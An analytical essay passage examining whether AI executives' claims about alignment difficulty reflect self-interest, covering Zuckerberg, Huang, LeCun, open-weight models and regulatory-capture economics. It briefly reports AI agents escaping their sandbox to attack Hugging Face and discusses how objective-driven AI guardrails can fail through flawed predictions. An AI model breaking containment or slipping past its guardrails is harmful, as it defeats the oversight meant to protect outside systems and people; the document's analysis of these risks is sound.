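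Legal liability can close part of this gap. If courts made the developer pay for a tenth of the harm to outsiders, it would owe $10 million a year in damages. Added to what customers would pay to be rid of the flaw, that would make the repair worthwhile. Meta's Alexandr Wang made this point alongside Zuckerberg, saying that labs face "significant liability if their models cause harm". Meta's position therefore rests on both the market and the courts, which makes it stronger than if it relied on the market alone. But victims have to find out which company's agent harmed them and prove it. A company also cannot pay more than everything it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the largest harms.

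Markets also depend on repeated experience. Customers abandon an unreliable car because thousands of similar cars have already broken down. That process should work quite well for AI agents that book the wrong flight. It can't work for failures that first appear when a model is capable enough to do great damage, because customers would learn of them too late. Those failures are the main worry about highly capable AI.

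Zuckerberg appears to accept that customers need some help judging alignment. He called the use of independent evaluators "industry best practice" and said that a larger and more diverse group of them would improve safety work. Evaluators would have much less to do if customers could judge alignment well enough themselves. Under his proposal, each company decides whether to invite evaluators and what to do if they find a problem.

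Zuckerberg explains why companies will work hard to fix misalignment that annoys users, but he largely doesn't address the more dangerous kind. This gap in his reasoning isn't evidence of bad faith. He stated his premises publicly, where anyone can check them, and nothing he wrote implies that he is hiding something he knows. His disagreement seems sincere, though he has little business reason to look for the gap.

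### "The risk is nil"

Nvidia's Jensen Huang told CBS in September 2026 that 2030 would not be the end of the world and that "there is a 0% chance" of it, according to Hong (2026) in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*, also links the 0% figure to 2030.

The claim that AI won't end the world by 2030 is far weaker than the claim that it never will. Someone very worried about alignment could agree with the weaker claim because they expect dangerous systems to arrive later, perhaps in 2035, or because they expect disasters that fall well short of ending the world. Amodei's botnet forecast, for example, could come true without making Huang wrong.

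We will learn very little from 2030 about who was right. We would expect the world to still be here in 2031 if alignment is easy, but also if alignment is hard and the most dangerous systems take longer to build.

Taken literally, 0% is impossible to defend even for 2030, because it means no evidence could change the speaker's mind. Huang probably meant the chance was too small to be worth discussing, which is how people usually talk in television interviews. But he also complained that the warnings were not grounded in "science", and no scientific method yields his figure either. Any forecast about systems nobody has built, frightening or comforting, has to rest on arguments and on evidence from weaker systems.

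Huang's other remarks that month show his broader view. Ruberry (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*, reports that he called fears about AI's existential threats a "distraction" on the podcast *The Ezra Klein Show*, without attaching a date. This challenges claim A. At a conference held by the software company Salesforce on 15 September, he called the choice between speed and safe products "a false choice". He told companies to pause if they found a product unsafe, and otherwise to "run as fast as they can". This is close to claim B because it assumes that developers can find and fix problems as they go.

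He told CBS that concerns about AI safety were legitimate and that companies should put engineering resources into safety and verification. He opposes new laws because he sees safety as mainly an engineering problem, and he wants governments to hold companies to existing laws. His view is partly reasonable, since engineers will have to do most of the alignment work under any law. But governments certify aircraft even though aircraft safety is also an engineering problem, so calling AI safety an engineering problem doesn't settle whether AI needs its own rules.

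On the podcast, Huang also said that if labs insist that nobody can control their products, "we have to shut the labs down". He seems to have meant this as a challenge to people whose warnings he finds insincere, but taken literally, it resembles Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop building in that case. They disagree about whether the condition holds, and the answer is less obvious than Huang implies. According to Axios, people at the labs admit that they can't *fully* control their models. Huang did not specify how much control is enough, so it is unclear whether that admission would meet his condition.

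Others have made milder versions of the same claim. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist whose company AI Fund builds start-ups, spoke at the same Senate forum as Casado. Ng (2023), in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, described fears of catastrophe as "vastly overhyped". This is easier to defend than a claim of zero risk because it allows for some risk.

Huang's confidence goes well beyond any evidence he offered, and it suits a company that sells chips to all the competing AI developers. But to say that he is playing down the risk, we would need reason to think his own evidence points to a higher figure. As the head of a chip company, he may never have studied the case for worry closely, and his remark about 2030 is probably a sincere belief, loosely expressed. His claim that existential fears lack any scientific basis is harder to excuse after the attack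 on Hugging Face, which fell far short of threatening humanity but was the kind of observation he says is missing.

### "A different design will be safe"

In the autumn of 2023, LeCun argued on Twitter with Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who had warned about the dangers of AI. He called their doomsday scenarios "preposterous" and opposed regulation of AI research and development, though he accepted regulation of products. He feared that rules on research would leave a few companies in control of AI. The Decoder, which reported the exchange, writes that LeCun thought the alarm about existing language models was overblown, and that he was working on a different kind of system that people could control through objectives and guardrails.

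A language model produces its answer piece by piece, and its developers influence the result by training it towards good behaviour. They hope that the habits they have instilled will hold in new situations, but users often find a form of words that gets round them. LeCun's alternative, which he calls objective-driven AI, plans before it acts. In outline, it has a world model, meaning a component that predicts what would happen if the system took a given course of action. The system imagines many possible plans, predicts the result of each, and picks the plan with the lowest total cost:

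total cost = shortfall on the task + penalties for breaking guardrails

If the penalties are large enough, the system will reject any plan that it predicts will break a guardrail, however well that plan would do the job. This approach is attractive because the guardrails apply every time the system acts, and a user can change the task but not the penalties. Engineers can also specify what the system should avoid, instead of hoping it learned the right lesson from examples.

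Designers who rely on guardrails still have to think of everything that matters. For example, a delivery drone required to stay at least five metres from people might keep its distance from a rider but frighten her horse. This is the King Midas problem, in which a system does what its designers specified rather than what they intended, and it can arise with each guardrail. The more situations the system might face, the more chances there are to leave something out.

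The guardrail also relies on predictions, which can be wrong. If the drone doesn't recognise a woman under an umbrella as a person, it will compute no penalty for flying close to her. Searching harder for short routes can make this worse, because the drone will also find more of the cases in which its predictions fail. If it considers 10,000 unsafe shortcuts and wrongly classes one in every thousand as safe, ten unsafe routes will pass the check. If those ten are shorter than every route that really is safe, the drone will choose one of them every time, even though its safety check is right 99.9% of the time.

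Engineers can measure and correct these errors for something as simple as distance, but the system would have to learn from data what a guardrail such as "do not deceive anyone" or "do not harm people's interests" means. Engineers would then need to check what it had learned, and would face the same opacity problem that Andreessen Horowitz said was solved. LeCun also wants powerful AI to be open, and anyone who downloads an open model of this kind could set the penalties to zero.

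None of this shows that the design is a bad idea. It might well be easier to align than a language model, and it gives engineers clearer places to look when something goes wrong. LeCun argues that developers can build safe AI by building it differently, which is a version of claim B. His argument is much less reassuring about the systems that companies are selling now. OpenAI's Greg Brockman said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra could qualify as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities. Whether or not Brockman is right, labs aren't waiting for LeCun's design, and even if that design is safe, it doesn't make their systems safe.

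LeCun also argued that calls to regulate research imply that the people doing it are incompetent, reckless, self-destructive or evil. His argument overlooks the possibility that competent and decent people take more risk than they would like because they expect a competitor to go ahead anyway. Amodei requested a coordinated slowdown because of that worry.

In The Decoder's view, LeCun was speaking for himself and not for Meta. He had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Hinton and Bengio, and could have worked almost anywhere. The Decoder also suggests that Meta's policy of open release may have begun with him. This seems right, and LeCun's views about alignment are best treated as sincere disagreement. He gave a technical reason for them that other researchers can test. His signature on the letter to Biden counts against him, although nobody has shown that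 he wrote or endorsed that particular sentence.

### "Openness makes models safer"

On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, IBM and more than a dozen other technology companies that release open-weight models or depend on them published a letter asking policymakers not to ban open models. SiliconANGLE (2026) links the letter to reports that some Trump administration officials wanted to limit such models, many of the most popular of which are Chinese. The State of AI reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter in his first post on X and wrote that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity".

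Whether a company supports the letter doesn't depend on whether it has a safety mission. OpenAI was missing from the original list of signatories but soon backed the letter, according to TechRadar. The signatories argued mainly about access, competition and American leadership, and Huang's sentence about safety is too short to count as a claim that alignment is easy.

The argument that openness strengthens safety still has some merit. Transluce ran its demonstration on a small version of Llama 3.1, a model that Meta had published, and outside researchers can't do that kind of work on a model whose internals they can't see. Open release therefore probably does help people understand alignment, which supports claim B. But nobody can recall an openly released model if it has a dangerous flaw, and whether the benefit outweighs that risk depends on how capable the model is. Studying a small model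 that makes mistakes with decimals endangers nobody, but a model that could run a botnet might be dangerous. A general statement that openness strengthens safety leaves out that difference. It is one-sided advocacy, but the benefit it describes is real, and the signatories could easily believe in it.

### Statements that do not fit

Self-interest alone does not explain what these companies say. When Zuckerberg made his market argument in September, Wang, who is also senior at Meta, called racing towards AI that improves itself "one of the riskiest pathways for potential loss of control to powerful models". Asianet Newsable also quotes him as wanting external evaluators, and independent oversight of the safety criteria that a model must meet before launch. His position is close to claim A, at least for one kind of AI.

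Wang may have meant every word, but the remark did little harm to Meta's interests. He and Zuckerberg were explaining why Meta devotes most of its computing power to serving users instead of building self-improving AI. Zuckerberg called that choice "one of the best ways" to develop the technology safely. A warning about self-improvement therefore made Meta's strategy look responsible and its rivals' strategies look dangerous. It also did not support any law that Meta opposed.

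Even so, the remark does not fit well with the idea that developers without a safety mission simply deny the problem. A company that wanted the public to think of alignment as routine would do better not to mention loss of control. Wang's call in November for the whole industry to leave its "default path" is more awkward for Meta, because Meta would have to change course too.

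## The accusation that safety-focused labs seek regulatory capture

An opponent of regulation can make alignment seem less difficult without mentioning it, by accusing safety-focused labs of seeking regulatory capture. If people think that Anthropic and OpenAI warn of danger in order to win favourable rules, they will believe the warnings less. The accusation is also safer to make than a claim that the black-box problem is solved, because specialists can't refute it by pointing to the state of the research. Its usefulness to opponents of regulation isn't a reason to dismiss it. Economists have studied capture for more than fifty years, and some of their examples are very convincing.

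### How an industry profits from its own regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. An industry has good reason to use the government's power, because a government can force people to do things and a company can't. Stigler thought that an industry with enough political influence would usually prefer restrictions on new firms to a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms, which take a share of it.

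The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not allowed any new trunk airlines in the United States since its creation in 1938. Railways used state laws against trucks in a similar way. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with trains. Heavy trucks damage roads wherever they stop, so concern for the roads can't explain the difference. But when Stigler compared all 48 states, he found that weight limits were looser where roads were better, which suggests that the public's interest in its roads also had some influence.

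Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", although people now closely associate it with the idea. A retrospective in ProMarket argues that his most famous sentence claims too much. The economist Sam Peltzman holds the milder view that a rule can protect the public and large companies at the same time, as summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). For example, American drug companies must prove that new drugs are safe and effective, which large companies can afford far more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their cost led many smaller banks to leave the business.

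Stigler also thought that small firms have more weight in politics than in the market. When the government allocated oil import permits, the smallest refineries got permits equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, while the largest got 3.8%. The revenue thresholds in the state AI laws, which spare start-ups the heaviest duties, may be another example.

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains why harmful rules can attract respectable support. As a government economist in the 1970s, Yandle reviewed proposed regulations and tried to cut their cost. To his surprise, people from the affected industries were sometimes afraid that he would succeed. He compared them to bootleggers, who profited from selling illegal alcohol when the law closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the same law because they thought drinking was wrong, which gave politicians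 a good public reason for it.

R Street, a think tank that favours light regulation, applies this theory to AI and identifies safety advocates as the Baptists. Anthropic is harder to classify because it could be both a Baptist and a bootlegger. Its founders may sincerely fear AI and also profit from rules that respond to the fear. Yandle's theory does not require the Baptists to be lying, or even wrong, and the bootleggers' profits are not evidence about whether alcohol is harmful.

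### What a rule costs a large firm and a small one

Stigler's airlines benefited from a regulator that shut new rivals out completely. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, showed that a large firm can also gain from something that merely makes its rivals' work more expensive, even if its own costs rise too. When their costs rise, rivals sell less or charge more, and the large firm can raise its price or take some of their customers. If it keeps its output the same, the strategy pays when:

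rise in the market price > rise in the large firm's own cost per unit

Salop and Scheffman write that a mandatory product standard, for example, may exclude rivals while costing the firm that wants it almost nothing. To drive rivals out through a price war, a large firm would have to sell at a loss for years.

Suppose a law makes every AI developer spend $10 million a year on audits and safety paperwork. All the figures here are invented.

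| | Large firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $20 billion | $50 million |
| Profit before the law | $4 billion | $5 million |
| Cost of the law | $10 million | $10 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.05% | 20% |
| Profit after the law | $3.99 billion | a loss of $5 million |

The small firm closes. If the large firm wins half of the small firm's $50 million in sales and keeps half of that as profit, it gains $12.5 million, which is $2.5 million more than the law costs it. If the law instead exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, the small firm stays open and the large firm wins no new customers, so the law leaves the large firm $10 million worse off. A revenue threshold can therefore give the large firm a reason to oppose a law that it would otherwise have reason to support.

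The large firm gains in the first case only because its rival closes. Hviid and Olczak's *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* explains that the traditional theory is about variable costs, which grow with each unit a firm sells. A rise in those costs immediately pushes up a rival's price. A yearly audit costs the same however much the developer sells, so it gives a rival that stays in business little reason to charge more. Anyone who says that audits are a way to weaken competition therefore has to show that they would make some developers close or stop others from starting.

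It is difficult to show that regulation would keep new competitors from developing the most powerful models. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) quotes an economist at an American think tank who said the idea of regulatory barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply" when training a model costs a billion dollars. Audits costing $10 million would add 1% to that, and investors who can find $1 billion for a new developer can probably find $1.01 billion.

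### Who has made the charge

LeCun made this accusation early, in a post of 29 October 2023 that DailyAI reproduces. He wrote that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were doing "massive corporate lobbying" and were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He was replying to someone who shared the fears of Hinton and Bengio, and told him that he, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open AI research. This is very close to Yandle's theory, with executives as the bootleggers and worried scientists as the Baptists. Futurism reports that LeCun thought a few powerful companies taking over AI's future was a far bigger threat than AI running amok.

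LeCun also offered a different explanation that month. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* reports that he blamed calls for regulation on a "superiority complex" among companies that trust only themselves to build AI safely, an attitude he called "incredibly arrogant". Arrogance is a different fault from greed, because a company that really believes nobody else can be trusted is sincere when it asks for strict rules.

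In November 2025 LeCun repeated the charge after Anthropic reported a large cyberattack that, by its account, AI had carried out with almost no human oversight. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, had responded to the report by calling for tougher regulation. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to scare people into rules that would shut out open models. The dispute had little to do with alignment, since the reported danger was people using AI to attack others.

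A month earlier David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* traces the dispute to California's SB 53, which Anthropic was the only major AI company to support publicly. OpenAI said only after the bill passed that it could "live with it". Sacks, who is also a venture capitalist, held Anthropic "principally responsible" for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

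Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called the attack "perplexing". He said that Anthropic would have preferred a single federal standard and had backed the state bill only because Congress was moving so slowly. He argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could help the whole industry. He also feared that without modest rules now, the government might later overreact, as he thinks it did with nuclear power. This last argument implies a business interest in avoiding harsher regulation rather than in burdening rivals.

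Jensen Huang, Nvidia's CEO, was more cautious than Sacks. In an interview on the podcast *No Priors*, released in January 2026, he asked why executives were telling governments about the end of the world "to create regulations to suffocate startups". When a host asked whether he meant regulatory capture, Huang said he didn't know, and added that the pessimists were saying "a lot of very sensible things", according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensun Huang critiques 'well respected people who have painted a doomer narrative'*. But he said the intentions of companies asking for regulation were "clearly deeply conflicted", TechSpot reports. Nvidia and Anthropic had quarrelled in May 2025 over export controls on chips, which Anthropic wanted to tighten.

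Sacks returned to the subject in September 2026, after Amodei proposed that the leading labs slow down together and let outside evaluators into their offices. He told them to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He wrote that insisting on their own regulatory framework would be "just another bid for regulatory capture". Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column that agrees with him, quotes both remarks. Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, presents his challenge as the simple point that a company that wants to slow down doesn't need Washington's permission.

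That reply addresses a proposal to slow down alone, which Amodei did not make. A lab that slows down alone loses its lead to a competitor, and labs that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law, so he wants the government to mediate or allow the talks. The word "cartel" is not absurd, since rivals who agree to delay their next products could charge more for their current ones even if none of them cared about safety. But a cartel works badly when large competitors stay out, and Zuckerberg had refused to join.

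Later that month Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, called what OpenAI and Anthropic were doing "very dangerous". According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, he feared "an oligopoly that controls all of our policy here with the government". Lonsdale owns part of Anthropic and said he was proud to be an investor. His criticism is harder to explain by self-interest than Sacks's or Huang's, because he would gain if regulatory capture made Anthropic richer. But his stake is small, and new rules might hurt other companies backed by the venture capital firm he runs.

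Some people who worry about regulatory capture support regulation. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has called for an international AI agency, wrote in Communications of the ACM in 2023 that he was "really, really worried" about regulatory capture. He feared rules that protect established companies and do too little for everyone else. Marcus wanted stronger rules, so his worry can't be explained by a wish to avoid them.

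### Audits, licences and open models

Townhall makes the best case in the press for the charge. The column points out that Amodei's September essay asked for transparency and outside audits but did not mention product liability, the duty to pay for harm that a product causes. Audits are a fixed cost that large companies can easily absorb, while liability would cost Anthropic more as its models spread. On this view, Anthropic is asking for the kind of rule that hurts it least.

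Mark Zuckerberg admitted in a 2018 interview that complying with more social media rules was something "a larger company like ours inherently just has the resources to go do", whereas a company just getting started might struggle. Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* quotes the remark and applies it to Anthropic and OpenAI. The remark is good evidence about the fixed costs of compliance because Zuckerberg had nothing obvious to gain from pointing out that regulation would help Facebook.

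The remark is awkward for Meta now. Townhall's own figures put Meta's 2025 profit at over $60 billion and Anthropic's losses from 2021 to 2025 at between $10 billion and $15 billion. If the rules only imposed fixed costs, Meta should welcome the audits even more than Anthropic does. Yet the column names Meta as the competitor most exposed to regulation. Both claims can be true only if the rules would hurt Meta in some way other than through compliance costs.

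Open models provide the most likely explanation. Nobody can recall them after release, so a rule that required developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model would cost a closed lab very little and might end open release. Such a rule closely resembles Salop and Scheffman's product standard. LeCun's version of the charge is stronger than Sacks's because it concerns open models rather than start-ups in general. There would still be a safety argument for the rule, whoever profited from it.

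Some large companies may also want the law to require what they already do. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that such a law would let these companies avoid spending more on compliance while forcing "competitors" to operate "at that level". SB 53 fits this description fairly well. Anthropic already had a published safety policy, so the duty to publish one would have cost it little.

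A licensing system would come closest to what Stigler described. Axios compared three proposals in July 2026. Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block a model's release. Hassabis preferred a standards body that the industry would fund and the government would oversee. Its reviews would be voluntary at first but might become a condition of selling a model. Altman suggested an international forum that would certify countries and companies. Axios noted that start-ups and open-source developers would find a complex certification process much harder than the three executives' companies would.

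The FAA assesses whether an aircraft is safe, whereas the Civil Aeronautics Board could turn away even a safe airline, which made it useful to the airlines already flying. An AI agency would be more dangerous to competition if it could reject a safe model, or if established labs wrote its tests to fit their own products. Hassabis's version seems more exposed to the second danger because the industry would fund the body that sets the standards.

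Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues more generally against rules written for one technology. A few large companies gain a lot from shaping such rules, while everyone else loses only a little each, so the companies try harder to influence them. He would rather rely on older, broader laws that apply to everyone, such as liability for harm. Meta can make little use of this argument against Anthropic in particular, since he names "the Googles and Facebooks of the world" as the likely captors. Broad liability law would also do little about harms too large for a developer to pay for.

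### Labs that want weaker rules

Most people who accuse Anthropic of seeking capture mean that it wants strict rules to keep competitors out. Scholars use the term more broadly. Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. That influence can make a law too strict or too weak. By this definition, asking for a law isn't capture, and getting one is capture only if the law serves the company at the public's expense.

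In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most of the experts feared that industry would bring about weak rules or none. Only three interviews touched on companies using AI policy to affect competition, and in two of those the expert doubted that barriers to entry were a real concern. Most of the experts did not think that industry had captured American AI policy.

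Seventeen interviews is a small sample, and one of the reasons for doubt is now weaker. A think tank executive said that AI companies were not yet trying to protect their markets because they had not yet made their products profitable. By September 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had much more to protect. The experts' fear that rules would be too weak is now better supported, given how much money companies have since spent opposing regulation.

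AIAL's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (2026) tried to measure industry influence by searching 100 articles, all published around the final talks on the EU's AI Act or three international AI summits, for 27 known patterns of corporate capture. It found 249 cases. The count suggests that companies try to influence AI policy in many ways, but it can't establish whether the resulting policies hurt the public or whether safety-focused labs are worse than other companies.

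Anthropic's draft of a federal AI safety bill leaked to the press in September 2026. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reproduces a long defence of it by Anthony Cimino, who heads Anthropic's federal affairs team. The draft would have overridden some state law on AI safety. Cimino said that since 2024 Anthropic had supported overriding state law only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. He added that the draft left states free to protect children and whistleblowers, and kept their ordinary liability law. The last point partly answers Townhall's complaint about liability. Cimino also promised to rewrite the section on state law to clarify the states' role.

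The draft would also have let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, with an independent evaluator's assessment to support the request. Critics said the draft required the department to prove too much. Mowshowitz wanted the government to be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards. He thought Anthropic was putting its business interests first. He also objected that the draft took its catastrophe threshold from California law. The attack on Hugging Face fell far below that threshold. Cimino pointed out that the draft did require labs to report when a model breaks containment and gets into outside systems.

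Even on Mowshowitz's harsh reading, the leak is poor evidence for Sacks's charge. A lab that wanted to use government to keep rivals out would want it to be easy to block a model, but Anthropic's draft made it fairly hard. Overriding state law would save money for every developer that sells nationwide, including those that want no AI safety law at all. If the draft was self-serving, it was because it kept Anthropic's own burden low.

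OpenAI has resisted binding rules. It opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 and did not support SB 53 while it was a bill. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that favour regulation in public are much less supportive in private. OpenAI's record makes it hard to believe that it has been pushing for the strictest rules it can get. OpenAI may still be acting in its own interest, because a company can want just enough regulation to look responsible. Anthropic was more favourable to SB 1047, and told California's governor in August 2024 that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

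Capture also requires influence, and in the summer of 2026 Anthropic did not seem to have much. The Trump administration banned the export of Anthropic's newest models on national security grounds. Earlier, the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which stopped defence contractors from using its products, according to Reason. Anthropic might hope for a friendlier regulator in future, but these actions gave it more reason than most to expect that someone hostile may one day run any powerful AI agency it asks for.

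The accusation seems partly right. Some rules that safety-focused labs favour would burden open-weight developers more than others, and a licensing agency could end up protecting the companies that helped design it. But there is little evidence that the labs invented or exaggerated their warnings to gain an advantage over competitors. The laws Anthropic has supported were mild and mostly spared start-ups.

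### Discounting a witness and answering an argument

The accusation of regulatory capture can legitimately reduce the trust people place in a developer's word. When a chief executive says, "I've seen our internal results, and alignment is very hard," listeners who can't see the results have only his word for it. They have good reason to give it less weight if his company would profit from the rules that such fears encourage.

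Suppose he argues instead that a system with a slightly wrong goal would have reason to resist correction. Listeners can examine that reasoning for themselves. They might object that a system could be built to welcome correction, or that nothing in current models resembles a fixed goal. His shares in the company don't affect whether those objections succeed, so accusing him of wanting regulatory capture doesn't answer his argument.

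A company chooses which experiments to run and which results to publish, so a reader may reasonably suspect that it left duller results unpublished. That suspicion fades when other researchers repeat the experiment and get the same result. Anthropic's cyberattack report was harder to check because it relied partly on the company's own records. LeCun was right to ask whether the study was any good, but the answer depends on its methods and evidence. Critics can use the accusation about Anthropic's motive to decide where to look for mistakes, but not to show that the study contains any.

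Discounting a warning is also different from believing the opposite. If a man who sells umbrellas says that it will rain, customers who decide to ignore him should go back to whatever they thought before he spoke, not expect sunshine. Similarly, someone who concludes that Anthropic would warn about alignment whether or not it was hard should treat the warning as no evidence either way.

Whether a rule favours large companies is a separate question from whether the danger it addresses is real. Drug approval favours large companies, but some untested drugs would still poison people. Similarly, alignment could be very hard and a badly written AI law could hand the market to Anthropic, and neither claim is evidence against the other. Someone who believes both should want a better law, perhaps with higher thresholds or with tests that the labs don't write.

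The accusers' own claims should also be discounted for self-interest. Huang said of executives who ask for regulation that "obviously they're advocating for themselves", but he is an executive too, and a slowdown would reduce Nvidia's orders. When LeCun first made the charge, he worked for Meta, which relied on open models. Sacks is a venture capitalist who was defending start-ups. Wei and colleagues doubt that some companies' accusations of capture are sincere for this reason, and they include LeCun and Andreessen Horowitz as examples. That seems a little unfair to LeCun, whose views on openness look sincere. But even sincere claims need to be discounted, because people can easily come to believe what suits them.

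The accusers' arguments deserve the same treatment as Amodei's. The argument about fixed costs is correct no matter who makes it, and LeCun's worry about open models would be worth taking seriously even if Meta had paid him to express it. But we shouldn't take an accuser's word that the labs are exaggerating if we won't take the labs' word that they aren't. If the public needed a safety law, a company that persuaded legislators not to pass it may also have captured them, in Wei and colleagues' sense.

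## Tests of whether interest shapes what AI developers say

A company can have a strong motive to play down alignment difficulty and still say what it would have said without one. Someone selling a house may tell buyers that the street is quiet because that is true. To find out whether interest shaped a statement, we need to compare it with what the speaker, or someone similar, says when the stakes are different.

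At least four comparisons of this kind are possible for AI developers. It helps to decide beforehand what each result would mean, because almost any remark can look self-serving once we know who made it.

| Comparison | Expected if interest shapes statements | Would count against that |
|---|---|---|
| One person over time | His view changes when his employer's stake changes | He held the same view before and after |
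| One company in different settings | It admits more danger where a false statement is costly | It describes the danger in the same way everywhere |
| Different kinds of organisation | Those with money at stake support their claims less well | All support their claims equally well |
| Researchers with different employers | Joining a developer makes people think alignment is easier | People's views stay the same after they join |

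### LeCun before and after Meta's open models

Yann LeCun is a good subject for the first comparison because his employer's stake changed while he was a public figure. Meta began giving away powerful language models in 2023, and he left the company in late 2025. If Meta's interest led him to think AI is not an existential danger, he should have been more worried before 2023 or become more worried after he left.

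Yann LeCun joined Facebook, now Meta, at the end of 2013 to run its new AI laboratory, according to Gomes's *Facebook AI Director Yann LeCun on His Quest to Unleash Deep Learning*. In a 2014 question session on Reddit, he said that machines were still far too unintelligent to threaten humanity's existence, but that people should take the problem very seriously. City A.M.'s *Phew! Facebook’s AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat* reports a later session on Quora, where he said such a threat wasn't impossible but "we would have to be very stupid to let that happen".

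In February 2016 LeCun wrote on Facebook that an AI apocalypse was "extremely unlikely" and would take "many stupid engineering mistakes". He marked the post, reproduced in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser 2016), as not really serious. Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought LeCun was joking only about his plan to build a second AI to destroy the first. That seems right, since LeCun made much the same argument in earnest elsewhere. *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article he wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, argues that AI never had to evolve and so has no instinct to survive or dominate. It ends by predicting that even in the worst case "the robots will remain under our command".

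In 2023, Meta released Llama 2, a language model that businesses could use for free. Fast Company Middle East's *Why Meta's Yann LeCun isn't buying the AI doomer narrative* calls this an about-face, because the company had often resisted releasing such technology for fear of lawsuits and public anger. LeCun welcomed the change and called the risk that these models would destroy humanity "preposterous". He had been publicly dismissing that risk since about 2016, when Facebook had no open language models, so his view can't have come from a wish to defend them.

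LeCun's position also stayed the same after he left Meta. In June 2025, while he still worked there, he called Amodei "deluded about the dangers and power of current AI systems", according to The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split*. In the headline of an interview that Fortune (2026) published on 1 October, he again calls Amodei "deluded" and says he has "zero concerns" about human extinction. *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026) reports his explanation of the attack on Hugging Face. He said that OpenAI's agents had done what they were asked to do, and that OpenAI had designed their sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain them) terribly. This repeats his 2016 argument that AI becomes dangerous only if its builders are bad engineers.

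LeCun also wanted things that Meta didn't. In a 2026 speech at the United Nations, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he recalled trying to persuade Meta's leaders to take an important role in an international project to train a shared open model, but the idea "didn't quite fly". His attempt is evidence that he wasn't merely repeating his employer's line.

So LeCun's record counts against the idea that Meta's open-model strategy gave him his opinion. It is weaker evidence that interest had no effect on him, because every statement quoted above dates from after he joined Facebook, which planned to build AI into its products and already had some reason to prefer that the public not fear it. Statements from before he joined, at the end of 2013, would make a better baseline.

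LeCun still had a financial interest in AI after he left. Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026) reports that his new company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion from investors including Nvidia. In May 2026 he told Axios that chief executives "have a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell", as quoted in Capacity's *'Don't listen to CEOs'* (2026). LeCun is AMI's executive chairman, not its chief executive, but the warning applies nearly as well to him. His incentives conflict, however. Laws written out of fear of AI could hurt AMI, but the company sells an alternative to language models and would gain if customers thought they were dangerously hard to control, so LeCun gives up a good sales argument when he tells people not to worry about them.

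His tone has also changed more than his conclusion. In 2014 he asked people to take the problem very seriously, and by 2023 he was calling it preposterous. Meta's growing stake in open models may have led him to state his view more strongly without changing it. An ordinary quarrel would explain the change equally well. Hinton and Bengio began to warn the public about extinction in 2023, and people tend to state their views more strongly when famous colleagues contradict them. In June of that year he said in MIT Technology Review's *Meta's AI leaders want you to know fears over AI existential risk* (2023) that OpenAI wanted "to slam the door behind you" because it was ahead.

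LeCun's estimate of the danger from AI hardly changed between 2016 and 2026, even though AI improved enormously. That makes it less likely that he was following Meta's interest, but it doesn't show that his estimate is correct, and it leaves unclear what evidence would change his mind.

### Huang's four days in September

Jensen Huang's critics think he has changed his position. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, points out that Huang first said labs should pause or slow down if they felt out of control, and "weeks" later told CBS there was a 0% chance of AI ending the world by 2030. If he had become so much more confident in a month when a slowdown began to threaten Nvidia's sales, it would look as if that threat had influenced what he said.

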